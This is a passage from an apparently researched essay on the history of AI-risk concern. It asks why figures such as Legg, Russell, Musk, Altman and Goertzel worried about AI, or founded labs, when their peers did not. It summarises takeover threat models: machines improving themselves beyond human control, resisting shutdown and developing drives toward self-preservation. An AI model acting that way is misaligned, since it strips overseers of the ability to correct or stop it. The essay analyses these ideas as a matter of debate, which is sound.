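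Littman expected human-level AI earlier than Hinton did, and three years later he still called destruction by superintelligent machines pure science fiction. He rejected the danger because he did not think a machine could greatly increase its intelligence by introspection. He thought it would have to experiment on the real world, which takes time. He also thought that nobody could make AI provably friendly, since people had not managed this with one another in thousands of years. According to *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017), he still expected machines as smart as people eventually, probably a long time in the future, and still saw little value in long-term risk research.

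His dates should be treated with some caution, because he told Kruel's readers that he had mostly been joking about 2050. He had once plotted improvements in algorithms for a famously hard logic problem and found that the line reached an impossible value in that year. He also said that surveys like Kruel's were better evidence of researchers' state of mind than of the future.

Kruel later reworded the first question to ask about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. Four people who worked on general AI gave dates close to Legg's for a 50% chance of such AI. Richard Loosemore said 2020, Monica Anderson 2026, Eray Özkural 2030 and Laurent Orseau 2032. Kevin Korb, who worked on Bayesian reasoning, said 2200. John Tromp did not expect it in his lifetime, and Peter Gács thought jokes about stupid machines would stay topical for at least another 80 years.

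Legg's date was therefore ordinary among people trying to build general AI but early compared with the rest of the field. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the group from the AGI conferences also had the earliest median date. Kruel's interviews cannot show how large either camp was, because he wrote to famous researchers, authors he found by searching for terms such as AIXI, and people his readers suggested, then published whatever replies he received. Marvin Minsky, the first person he wrote to, never replied.

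### Unusual opinions or unusual conduct

The endorsers' predictions of when advanced AI would arrive did not set them apart from their peers. Legg predicted an early date, and Sutton's date of 2040 was ten years before the most-cited authors' median of 2050, but Hinton's date of 2070 was 20 years after it. Russell gave Etzioni the same answer as two thirds of the AAAI Fellows.

Few endorsers gave a probability of disaster, which makes it difficult to compare them with their peers. Legg's range was far higher than most of his peers would have given, even allowing for the condition attached to it. Russell claimed only that the risk was more than infinitesimal. The median machine-learning author in 2016 gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something as bad, and so may have been as pessimistic as Russell and was certainly more pessimistic than Suleyman sounded in 2015.

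The endorsers were most unusual in speaking up and in thinking that the work should start soon. By 2013, at least 15 of the 100 most-cited authors had privately reported a substantial chance of a bad outcome. Two years later, Scott Alexander of Slate Star Codex listed only ten living researchers who had made strong public statements about superintelligence, and some of those were optimists. The two counts measure slightly different things, because seeing a 15% chance of a bad outcome is a weaker view than Alexander was looking for. Still, most researchers who worried in 2013 seem to have kept it to themselves.

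Grace's survey probably makes the endorsers look closer to their peers than they were in 2014. When she and her colleagues sent it out, respondents had had two years to hear about Bostrom's book and the open letter, and AlphaGo had just beaten Lee Sedol. Nobody had asked a comparable sample about Russell's argument before the publicity. The best substitute is Müller and Bostrom's small group of most-cited authors, who already saw a real chance of catastrophe.

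AI Impacts repeated its survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers, and Grace discussed it on the Future of Life Institute's *Katja Grace on the Largest Survey of AI Researchers*. Researchers now gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, about 15 years earlier than before. That shift was roughly two thirds of the gap that once separated the most-cited authors' dates from Legg's. The equivalent date for every occupation was still as late as 2116. Despite the earlier dates, the median chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was 5%, the same as in 2016.

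## Whether belief in near-term AGI explains both founding labs and worrying

Legg's dates for human-level AI were early for the field but ordinary among people trying to build it. This suggests that belief in near-term AGI could explain why several people who endorsed concern about AI risk also founded AGI companies. Someone who thinks AGI may come within a few decades has a reason to build it, because they could succeed during their career, and a reason to fear it, because the danger could arrive in the same period.

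CSER reported that the open letter was signed by all three founders of DeepMind, both founders of the San Francisco start-up Vicarious, and Musk. Ilya Sutskever, who had worked on the 2012 photograph-sorting network, signed as a Google researcher. He and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015.

Other explanations are possible. Fear of AI may have driven people to start labs, as OpenAI's founders said it drove them. Founders may instead have started their companies first, then talked about risk to attract staff or look responsible. Or a small circle of investors may have both funded the labs and spread the worry.

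Founders could worry more than other researchers just because they are more likely to expect AGI soon. Suppose 100 researchers out of 1,000 expect AGI soon, and of these 10% start a company and 50% worry. Of the other 900, 1% start a company and 10% worry. Suppose also that within each group, founders are as likely to worry as non-founders. Overall, about 31% of founders would still worry, compared with about 14% of non-founders. A high rate of worry among founders therefore isn't enough to show whether belief in near-term AGI explains both founding and worrying. Testing that requires comparing founders and non-founders with the same timeline.

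Other explanations lead to different predictions. If fear of AI drives people to found labs, founders should have been afraid before they founded them, and people who expect AGI soon but don't fear it should rarely found one. If founders talk about risk to benefit their companies, they should start doing so after the founding and sound more alarmed in public than in private. If investors spread the worry, the founders they funded should share it.

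### DeepMind

Legg fits the common-cause explanation better than anyone else. According to TIME, he took his forecast seriously enough to go back to university in 2003 to learn more about AI. He had published his warnings by 2008, two years before DeepMind was founded, so he did not invent them to help the company.

It is less clear that worry was a reason for starting DeepMind. Shortly before the company began, Legg suggested in an online comment that a parent organisation should back several AGI teams and develop general ideas about safety in the background. Once a team made serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible. The plan addressed the danger, but its purpose was to build AGI. Hassabis said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator’s dilemma* (2026) that the founders had wanted DeepMind to be the first company to build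 AGI, and had wanted to apply it mainly to scientific problems.

DeepMind's early money came through people who were much more worried. Hassabis spoke in August 2010 at the Singularity Summit, hosted by the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), and argued that AGI researchers should copy the brain's general methods of processing information, not its physical wiring. Hodson reports that Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Peter Thiel, the billionaire who funded the event. *Book Review*, an essay on Sebastian Mallaby's history of DeepMind, adds that Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, one of the best-known critics of reckless AGI development, who introduced them both to Thiel. Thiel then supplied £1.4 million of the company's first £2 million.

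Thiel, by contrast, said at the 2009 summit that he worried less about a robot uprising than about the Singularity taking too long to arrive, because he thought the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline. He also liked unfashionable investments. According to *Book review*, another discussion of Mallaby's book, DeepMind appealed to him in 2010 partly because it was unfashionable, but by late 2012 he would not invest more because he thought it had become too expensive and too mainstream. He thought this even though most of the field still considered AGI a fantasy.

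Musk also invested in DeepMind after meeting Hassabis at the SpaceX factory, where, LGT reports, each man argued that his own project was the most important in the world. Musk told CNBC in June 2014 that he had invested in DeepMind and Vicarious mainly to keep an eye on AI, not to make money. Jaan Tallinn, who would help pay for the Puerto Rico conference, invested in later rounds and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

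This circle of investors provided the money DeepMind needed to exist. Their funding does not explain Legg's worry, because he was worried before they invested and the largest early investor did not share that worry.

### Vicarious

The founders of Vicarious, Dileep George and Scott Phoenix, wanted to build software that learns and thinks like the human brain. *In development* (Mangalindan, 2015) reported that they had raised $70 million from backers including Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. In 2013 they announced a program that could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Phoenix hoped that robots running their software would one day clean up the Fukushima reactor and treat Ebola patients. Before starting the company, he was an entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm.

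George's views do not fit the common-cause explanation. The World Economic Forum published an essay of his under the headline *No, the robots are not about to rise up and destroy us all*, and Fortune reprinted it in January 2016 as *Artificial Intelligence Is Going to Make the World 'Thrive'* (George, 2016). In the reprint, he wrote that researchers would create human-level AI slowly and that it was "many years and fundamental discoveries away". He called the apocalyptic scenarios in the media a hyperbolic misrepresentation of the real risks.

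George thought it very unlikely that a robot could be clever enough to dry up the oceans without understanding why that would be a problem. Russell's answer to Rodney Brooks applies here too, since a machine can understand a problem and still have no reason to avoid it. George's better argument was that companies would probably announce each step towards AGI, because it would bring them money and attention, so the public would see AGI coming. That makes a surprise less likely, but competitors would also learn from the announcements which methods work.

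George also said in his essay that Vicarious had contributed to the open letter and the research document. He gave "legal frameworks for autonomous vehicles" and algorithms for verification as examples of their content. Both examples are in the document, but George did not mention its pages on machines that resist shutdown.

George may have been more worried in private, since he, like Hassabis, had investors and future customers to reassure. But if he meant what he wrote, people can start an AGI company without expecting AGI soon or fearing it much. They need only believe that AGI is possible and that the steps toward it will be worth money. Musk's investment does not seem to have made George share Musk's fears.

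### OpenAI

OpenAI is the best example of fear leading someone to found a lab. Google's purchase of DeepMind alarmed Musk, who, according to Walter Isaacson's biography, had tried to raise the money to buy the company himself. At the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he testified that he had once asked Larry Page of Google what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account in The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*, Page answered that this would be fine as long as AI survived, and called him a "speciesist" for caring more about humans. Musk said OpenAI existed because of this remark, and that he had wanted the opposite of Google, "an open-source nonprofit".

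Musk said this under oath, but he was describing old conversations while suing a competitor of his own AI company. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, told the jury that Musk had pushed for a for-profit structure and left when he could not have full control (Gold, Delouya and Maruf, 2026, *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial*). The jury rejected the lawsuit in May (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but the verdict does not settle what anyone had feared 11 years earlier.

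Emails from 2015 and 2016 are better evidence. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins with a message that Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, sent to Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering "whether it’s possible to stop humanity from developing AI" and had decided that it almost certainly was not. If someone was going to build it anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a non-profit. In June he described the mission as creating the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". By November he planned bylaws that would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity.

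Fear of AGI is normally a reason not to build it. It becomes a reason to build it only for someone who also believes, as Altman expressed in his message, that AGI will come regardless, that the likely winner is not careful enough, and that a new competitor could do better.

Even then the reasoning can fail. Suppose the chance of disaster is 20% if Google builds AGI first and 10% if a more careful laboratory does. A new careful laboratory with a 30% chance of winning reduces the overall risk to 17%. But competition makes every laboratory hurry, and if that adds more than three percentage points to the risk whoever wins, the new laboratory has increased the overall risk. Musk now seems to think something like this happened. He told The Economist's editor in an interview that founding OpenAI had accelerated the race he had hoped to slow (*Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google,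 not dominate AI*, The News International, 2026). Since founding OpenAI, he has started another AI company, xAI, which the trial judge found ironic given the risks his lawyers wanted to discuss.

OpenAI's founders disagreed about how soon AGI might arrive. In February 2016 Musk wrote that the chance of "DeepMind creating a deep mind" might not pass 50% within two or three years but would probably pass 10%. If he meant human-level AI, this was slightly bolder than Legg's 2011 forecast of a 10% chance by 2018, since Musk was writing about one company. Sutskever, the leading researcher in the exchange, replied that they could not build AI yet because they lacked key ideas. He said that unsupervised learning, transfer between tasks and learning over a lifetime were unsolved, and that the field was doing badly with language. He expected significant progress in the coming years but gave no date.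 In the launch announcement, the founders wrote that it was hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

### Risk as a recruiting pitch

OpenAI used its mission to recruit. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. One researcher had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, while OpenAI at first offered its founding team $175,000 plus stock. When DeepMind prepared counteroffers, Altman reported that his recruits were not tempted, because DeepMind did not have "'do the right thing' on their side", but he still raised their pay.

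However, the founders expressed their fear more in private than in public. In February 2015, three months before his proposal to Musk, Altman had published an essay calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. The draft openings that he and Musk exchanged in December mention benefits to humanity and the danger of concentrated power, but not extinction. If they had adopted the fear to attract researchers, they would hardly have left it out of the paragraph they expected everyone to read. Altman did have a motive to express fear in his private messages, since he wanted money and support from Musk, whose fears were well known. His February essay is therefore better evidence of his sincerity than the emails.

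OpenAI was open about its research partly to help it recruit. In January 2016 a correspondent warned Musk that publishing everything might increase the danger. Sutskever answered that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was right for the time being "for recruitment purposes".

The founders also feared different things. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would mean "one mind to rule the world". In September 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, told Musk that they shared his concern that Hassabis might create "an AGI dictatorship", a line that Tech Emails also quotes. But they did not want to give Musk the power to create one either. A perfectly obedient AGI would not protect against a dictatorship, and could make one easier to create. Much of the motive for OpenAI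 was therefore worry about who would control AGI, which differs from claim 4 (catastrophe without malice).

Hassabis has given a less flattering account of OpenAI's origins. When Fortune's interviewer suggested that the DeepMind sale had led to OpenAI, he spoke of "butterfly effects" and partly credited AlphaGo, saying that OpenAI's founders had watched its match and wanted some of the action. They may have, but AlphaGo played Lee Sedol in March 2016, three months after OpenAI launched.

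### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel was working on AGI and gave an early date for it, but he was much less worried about the risks. He ran the company Novamente and the open-source project OpenCog. He had once been Legg's boss, and the two popularised the term AGI. In a 2006 talk he argued that ten years might be enough to reach a positive Singularity if people really tried.

He explained his disagreement with the worriers in Goertzel (2010), *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, which IEET, a think tank on emerging technologies, also published. By the "Scary Idea" he meant the claim that building advanced AGI without a design that is provably safe is highly likely to end the human race. Since nobody had published a clear argument for this, he assembled one himself from four premises:

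1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, it is fairly likely to improve itself so fast that people cannot stop it.
4. Such a rapid improvement will probably produce a machine that does not respect people's right to exist, unless its builders proved its design safe in advance.

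Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the rest. He thought human values were robust, because they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. He accepted that a machine could improve itself very rapidly, but only after it had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He also doubted that anyone could design a provably safe AGI that would run on a real computer, because "safety" is too vague to state as a mathematical goal and a proof about a physical machine would depend on physics that later scientists might revise.

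Goertzel objected to the words "highly likely". He agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but complained that showing something is possible is very different from showing that it is likely. That is fair, but his relaxed conclusion does not follow. Someone who gave each of the four steps a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain only a 24% chance. They would reject the Scary Idea as Goertzel stated it and still have good reason to be very frightened.

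Goertzel proposed building early AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment. People would then decide together what to do next, and might choose to pause. But he wrote that humanity was not going to halt technological progress voluntarily, so he seems not to have expected a pause. He was more worried about "nasty humans" misusing early systems, and about the sick people who would die if fear delayed AGI.

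Goertzel's history counts against the idea that the worry came from moving in the same circle. The Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and gave him the title of Director of Research. He was closer than Hassabis to the people who most feared AGI, and they did not persuade him. *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (Muehlhauser and Goertzel, 2012) still opens with a list of points on which the two agreed, including that humanity was on a risky course in general.

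He had also noticed that founding a project might affect someone's opinion of the risk. He pointed out that anyone who fully accepted the Scary Idea should stop building AGI, and his critics had told him they hoped OpenCog would fail. So a founder has a motive to play down the risk as well as to talk about it.

### Founders in every part of the table

Russell is the opposite exception, since he was very worried but had no AGI forecast and founded no AGI company. His worry led him to found a research centre at Berkeley instead. He did not share Altman's belief that the best response to a dangerous race was to enter it.

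The table places these people by what they wrote or said up to about 2016, with any AGI laboratory they had founded by then in brackets:

| | Seriously worried about catastrophe from AI | Less worried |
|---|---|---|
| AGI perhaps within a few decades | Legg (DeepMind), Musk (OpenAI), probably Hassabis (DeepMind) | Goertzel (Novamente, OpenCog), Sutton |
| Later, or no date | Altman (OpenAI), Russell, Hinton | George (Vicarious), Suleyman (DeepMind), Ng |

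Some of these placements are uncertain. Hassabis is in the top left because of the contract with Google and his later recollections, although his public statements in 2015 would put him with George. Altman might have had an early date in mind but not published it. Sutton expected danger mainly if people tried to enslave AIs.

Even so, there are founders in all four groups. Expecting AGI early did not guarantee worry, as Goertzel shows, and people could worry or start a laboratory without committing to an early date. Belief in near-term AGI explains both the founding and the worrying well for Legg and probably for Hassabis, but fear better explains the founding of OpenAI. A weaker explanation is that nearly all the founders and worriers took AGI seriously as something people could build, but this does not explain why Legg and Goertzel, who had worked together and both expected AGI early, disagreed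 about the danger.

One clear exception is enough to refute a universal rule, but 11 people are too few to show how strong a tendency is. Their cases are also not independent, because Musk put money into all three laboratories, Thiel backed DeepMind and pledged money to OpenAI, and OpenAI began largely as a reaction to DeepMind's sale. If half of all AGI laboratories had a worried founder, two unrelated laboratories would both have one by chance a quarter of the time, and the coincidence is even less surprising when the second laboratory exists because of the first.

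Success also affects who appears in the table. A researcher who expected AGI soon, had no worries about it and failed to raise money in 2010 would probably be unknown today. A fairer test would need people chosen without regard to fame. Grace's 2016 survey already covered both timelines and risks, so a similar survey would only need to add a question about whether respondents had started or joined a laboratory trying to build AGI.

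## Other explanations for why they differed from their peers

Timelines cannot explain why Legg worried and Goertzel did not, since both expected AGI early. They also cannot explain Russell's concern, since he gave no date. A better explanation would be something that the endorsers had before they became worried and that most of their colleagues lacked.

### Intelligence as maximising an objective

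Russell and Legg define intelligence in nearly the same way. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell told a US Senate forum that machines are intelligent to the extent that we can expect their actions to achieve their objectives.

Someone who thinks of intelligence this way is close to accepting claim 4, that AI could cause a catastrophe without malice. The definition doesn't specify the objective, so a more intelligent machine with a bad objective is better at producing the bad result. People who think intelligence includes good sense, as Dileep George of Vicarious seemed to, find this harder to accept.

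Most of the field defined intelligence as Russell did, as the open letter's summary of AI research shows. Hutter is the clearest counterexample to the idea that this definition led researchers to worry about AI risk. Legg's formula builds on Hutter's theory, yet Hutter wrote about the end of human control without recommending that anyone prevent it.

Russell's history is also a problem for this explanation. In Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), he said he had started thinking about rational decision-making during his thesis research in the 1980s. He saw then that perfect rationality is impossible, because it requires optimising over the entire future. He estimated that his trip to the conference where the interview took place involved about 1.3 billion physical actions. Nobody could plan that many steps one at a time, so people think in large units,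 such as booking a flight or taking a taxi.

Russell had therefore thought about machines in these terms for more than 20 years before he began to warn the public. By 2015 he saw fewer obstacles to human-level AI. Machines could not yet invent large units of action for themselves, but he told Quanta Magazine that if researchers solved two or three problems of that kind, he was not sure any major obstacle would remain. He based his argument on the definition, but he probably became alarmed because the field had begun to succeed.

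### Who knew whom, and since when

GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014) ends by listing Horvitz, Selman, Shanahan and Bostrom as other people to talk to. All four attended or helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting 11 months later. So a small network of people interested in the subject existed before *Superintelligence* came out. Its institutions also overlapped. Russell advised both CSER and FLI, and CSER counted its three founders and its advisers Margaret Boden, Hawking, Musk and Shanahan among the letter's early signers.

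If these contacts produced the worry, they should have come before it.

| Person | Earliest dated sign of the belief | Earliest dated tie to writers or institutes concerned with the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Asked what success would mean in his textbook's first edition (1995) | Discussed Yudkowsky's and Omohundro's arguments in the 2010 edition; on CSER's advisory board by February 2014 |
| Legg | Forecast AGI from about 1999; warned of the danger in his 2008 thesis | Referred readers to the Singularity Institute in the same thesis |
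| Hassabis | Negotiated over control of AGI in the year before the 2014 sale | Spoke at the Singularity Summit in August 2010 |
| Shanahan | Began his book around 2013 | On the list in GiveWell's notes in February 2014; a CSER adviser by January 2015 |
| Goertzel | Rejected the "Scary Idea" in 2010 | Became the Singularity Institute's Director of Research in 2008 |

Russell was clearly raising his question before CSER and FLI existed. He told Quanta Magazine that he had put it in the textbook because people in AI did not seem to be thinking about it much, probably because success was too far away. In the late 1990s he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture", which, according to GiveWell, left him with the impression that most of the field was not interested in the long-term effects of major advances.

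Contact with other writers seems to have given Russell a sharper argument for a worry that he already had in some form. CSER's *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014) reports his view that critics had refuted many weak arguments for AI risk but had left the more substantial ones, by Omohundro, Bostrom and others, largely unchallenged. When Quanta Magazine asked what worried him, he used Bostrom's paperclip example.

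It is harder to establish whether the others were worried about AI before they encountered the Singularity Institute's ideas. Legg was forecasting AGI before Yudkowsky co-founded the institute in 2000, but his earliest dated warning already mentions it. Nobody seems to have recorded when Shanahan first encountered these ideas. Hassabis went to the 2010 summit to find an investor, so his attendance is little evidence of what he feared.

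Books could also influence researchers without any personal tie. Legg arrived at his forecast after reading Ray Kurzweil, and the roboticist Andrew Davison, whom Slate Star Codex quotes, found Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* "sensational but on the whole extremely compelling". Because Kurzweil was an optimist, though, his books better explain when these researchers expected advanced AI than why they worried about it.

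Goertzel had closer ties to the Singularity Institute than almost anyone in AI and still disagreed with it, so contact alone was not enough to persuade researchers.

### A survey of 111 experts

A related explanation is that the sceptics had not come across the arguments. In November 2014, MIRI suggested this about some commenters on Lanier's essay, who probably had not had time to read Bostrom's book. A decade later, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested the idea on a larger group.

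Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS (formerly NIPS). Of these, 111 (about 10%) replied, and 87 reached the last third of the questionnaire. Two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers, mostly from the Cambridge fellowship where Field did the study. They rated how well they knew four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly."

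Field found two clusters of opinion. In one, people who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own tended to think that catastrophic risks were overstated and that people could always turn a bad system off. In the other, people who believed advanced AIs would develop drives towards self-preservation and control tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

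These clusters group statements rather than people, and many respondents must have held a mixture of views. Field linked two statements if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at 0.25 one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% agreed with both.

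Many respondents did not know the safety terms. Sixty-three per cent had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the name for the general form of Russell's shutdown argument. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). Knowing the safety terms was almost unrelated to thinking that technical researchers should be concerned.

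Respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors, were less likely than the rest to think people could always turn a bad AI off (15% compared with 41%). But only about 20 to 25 respondents knew the term that well, so the 15% is three or four people. Those 20 to 25 probably included the safety researchers, whose average answer was close to strong disagreement. If the group was 20 people, including seven safety researchers who all disagreed, then three of the other 13 agreed, or 23%. That is still lower than 41%, but with so few people the difference could easily be chance.

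Field concluded that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about the subject. Field's experiment also gives some reason to doubt the conclusion. Respondents read one of four short texts, assigned at random, including an excerpt by Russell and a WIRED article that mentioned neither AGI nor extinction. They rated Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but their opinions hardly changed after any of the texts. If people were sceptical mainly because they had never heard the argument, a good summary should have changed their opinions more, though a few minutes of reading is a weak test.

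The survey is poor evidence about 2015 because its respondents had seen ChatGPT, and "scalable oversight" only became a common term after 2016. Ignorance of the arguments was probably more common in 2015, when there was much less to read, so it may explain the views of ordinary researchers then better than those of Field's respondents. It does not explain the views of the best-known sceptics, since Ng and Etzioni had both served on the AAAI panel of 2008–09. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, even calls Etzioni an early leader in AI safety.

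### Acting on an argument without an experiment

Researchers may have read the same argument and disagreed about whether an argument alone could justify concern. Russell thought a convincing argument was enough, while Etzioni wanted evidence. *Superintelligence* met the same resistance. In *Diary of a Doomer*, a safety researcher who entered the field during the rise of deep learning recalls that colleagues often dismissed the book as "philosophy". One of Field's respondents similarly complained about the assigned reading: "There is no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

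Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that a cautious forecast of a toll bridge's revenue assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer designs the bridge for ten times as much. A researcher who will not predict disaster without data is cautious like the forecaster, whereas Russell wanted the field to be cautious like the engineer.

This fits Grace's 2016 survey, in which most respondents accepted Russell's argument but few thought it called for urgent work. The endorsers differed from these respondents most in thinking that the argument called for action.

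Legg fits this explanation less well. He accepted an abstract argument that AGI was dangerous, but doubted that abstract work could do much to make it safe. McAllester also preferred to wait for early systems to experiment on. Hutter, whose work is among the most abstract in AI research, did not treat his own conclusions as a reason to act.

This explanation may also be circular. If the only evidence that Russell was willing to act on abstract arguments is that he acted on the one about AI risk, the explanation just redescribes his behaviour. A fair test would compare how endorsers and sceptics responded to abstract arguments on other subjects, but nobody seems to have done this.

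Russell did understand what his colleagues wanted. He told GiveWell that the main obstacle was the lack of a technical framework, and suggested that about a dozen researchers spend a week or two on retreat to create one. He expected them to need a few more years to publish it and get useful results, and thought government science funders were unlikely to pay for anything before then.

Something like this happened, with private money. *Diary of a Doomer* dates a change in colleagues' attitudes to 2016, when *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and a first workshop on the subject at a major machine-learning conference gave it some legitimacy. Technical problems had made the subject respectable, but most researchers still weren't worried about it. Open mockery became less common, but when strangers at conferences heard that the memoir's author worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would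 say that this was cool and start describing their own work on computer vision.

### What it cost to speak

Russell gave GiveWell several reasons why his colleagues paid little attention to long-term risk. The subject had been associated with science fiction and with a fringe of the AI community that usually lacked technical credentials. Experts sometimes took talk of danger as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Thinking about long-term risk also took time away from their current projects.

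A secure position reduces some of the risks of speaking out. Russell and Shanahan were established professors, and no hiring committee could punish Legg or Hassabis once they had their own company. If security explains the endorsements, researchers in secure positions should have spoken out while others kept quiet.

Legg is a strong counterexample to the idea that professional security explains the difference. He published his clearest warning in a doctoral thesis and his most precise forecast as a postdoctoral researcher, when he had neither tenure nor a company. LeCun and Hinton had at least as much security as Russell, but LeCun was not worried and Hinton did not campaign. A researcher's position may affect whether he says what he believes, but it does not determine his beliefs.

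A researcher's standing also varied across the field. *Diary of a Doomer* describes its author's hope that Russell's warnings would settle whether serious researchers were concerned. Russell's eminence made it safer for him to speak, but deep-learning colleagues wrote him off as a practitioner of "good old-fashioned AI", the approach that preceded machine learning.

Security does help explain the silence of others. Slate Star Codex quotes Russell as finding that senior people who had never publicly shown any concern were "privately thinking that we do need to take this issue very seriously". Tenure cannot have removed every risk for these people, who could still lose colleagues' respect or harm the field's funding. Yampolskiy reports that some senior researchers contacted those who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they worried about how it might affect the development and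 funding of AI research.

The estimated number of silent worriers depends heavily on the share of worried researchers who spoke publicly. Ten public speakers would imply 20 worried researchers if half of them spoke, but 200 if only one in 20 did. Russell's remark suggests that the silent group was substantial, but he was a well-known advocate, so the colleagues who confided in him were probably more worried than average, and some may have agreed with him out of politeness. Müller and Bostrom's survey of the most-cited authors is better evidence of private worry. Silence should not count as hidden worry by default, because researchers who found the subject boring had no reason to speak.

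### Who gains from talk of danger

A more hostile explanation is that warnings serve as advertising. A company that says its product might end the world implies that it is extraordinarily powerful, which may interest investors.

Lanier made an early version of this charge when he called AI a religious myth. He argued that people in past religions thought they were serving a deity but in practice enriched its priests, and that belief in AI likewise enriched whoever ran the computers. He objected to the myth's economic effect, whether people welcomed the machines or feared them, and did not accuse Hawking or Musk of lying to sell anything.

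*Diary of a Doomer* describes the modern version, in which critics call fears of extinction a corporate scam, and replies that AI safety existed before DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. It is right that the idea didn't start with these companies. Russell had no AGI company, and Legg published his warning two years before he had one. But companies could still have found the fear useful later.

There is little sign that DeepMind or OpenAI used talk of danger as a sales pitch in 2014 and 2015. DeepMind had a reason to look powerful, yet Hassabis and Suleyman played the danger down, and OpenAI's founders left extinction out of the draft openings for their launch announcement.

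Academics had a different financial interest, which was research funding. Quanta Magazine reported that about 300 research groups had applied for money from Musk's gift by the end of March 2015. FLI made 37 awards that July, about one for every eight applicants. The prospect of a grant may have encouraged some people to sign the letter late. It doesn't explain well why about 70 people had signed by 11 January, four days before Musk announced the gift, unless they had heard in Puerto Rico that it was coming.

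Advocates have made the same accusation against the sceptics. Yampolskiy argues that people whose careers, funding and stock options depend on AI will struggle to accept that it may be unsafe, and compares them to tobacco companies. Russell noted that a major report on the future of AI, published during a period of very rapid progress, called superhuman robots probably impossible. He compared this to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure, and asked what could have motivated the change.

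Fear of hype was probably one reason their peers did not share the concern. The field had repeatedly promised too much and then lost its funding, and Slate Star Codex quotes LeCun's complaint that hype had "killed AI four times in the last five decades". A warning about superintelligence is a kind of hype, because it implies that AI is about to become enormously capable. Deep learning had also just begun to succeed after years as an underdog, and *Diary of a Doomer* suggests that its leaders did not want to hear that success might be bad.

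Financial self-interest is a plausible reason for researchers to dismiss the risk, but it doesn't explain their views in general. Legg had as large a financial stake in AI as almost anyone and thought it could kill everybody. Hinton worked for Google and was still pessimistic about controlling AI. Nils Nilsson had already retired from Stanford when he gave extinction almost no chance. Safety researchers' salaries also depend on concern about the risk, so anyone who discounts opinions for self-interest has to discount theirs too.

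### Where journalists and advocates looked

Some of the apparent pattern comes from how these researchers became known as a group. Alexander required strong public statements for his list on Slate Star Codex, and he thanked people from MIRI and FLI for suggestions, who would naturally have suggested researchers they knew.

Suppose 100 researchers are worried, and ten of them know someone at a risk institute. A writer looking for names finds eight of those ten, but only nine of the other 90. The resulting list has 17 names, and 47% of them have ties to an institute, although only 10% of worried researchers do. A reader would conclude that contact with the institutes leads to worry, even if contact has no effect. This is another reason to be careful about using the network around Russell to explain the researchers' concern.

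One of Alexander's readers suggested a different kind of selection. The reader argued that astrophysicists are unusually optimistic about microbes on Mars because optimists are more likely to enter the field, and that belief in superintelligence among AI researchers may be no more surprising. Alexander answered that people who reject AI researchers as biased and everyone else as ignorant have nobody left to trust. Another reader replied that both groups might really be untrustworthy, for different reasons. That is possible, but the same distrust would apply equally to the AI researchers who dismissed the danger. Optimism on entering the field also cannot explain why the endorsers differed from their peers, because their peers had entered it too.

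Journalists made the differences look larger than they were. Horvitz said on the radio programme *Science Friday* in April 2015 that the press had put him and Bill Gates "at different poles of this argument" by over-interpreting some of their words. Galef (2015) reported in *Russell, Horvitz, and Tegmark on Science Friday* that the two men had discussed the subject at length and agreed that it needed attention, though Horvitz remained largely optimistic.

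Selection explains why people remember Legg's 2008 thesis, but not why he wrote it, since nobody was then gathering examples of worried AI researchers for a newspaper. Grace's 2016 survey also found concern among conference authors whom she chose without regard to their fame or opinions.

The table compares these explanations with the four main cases.

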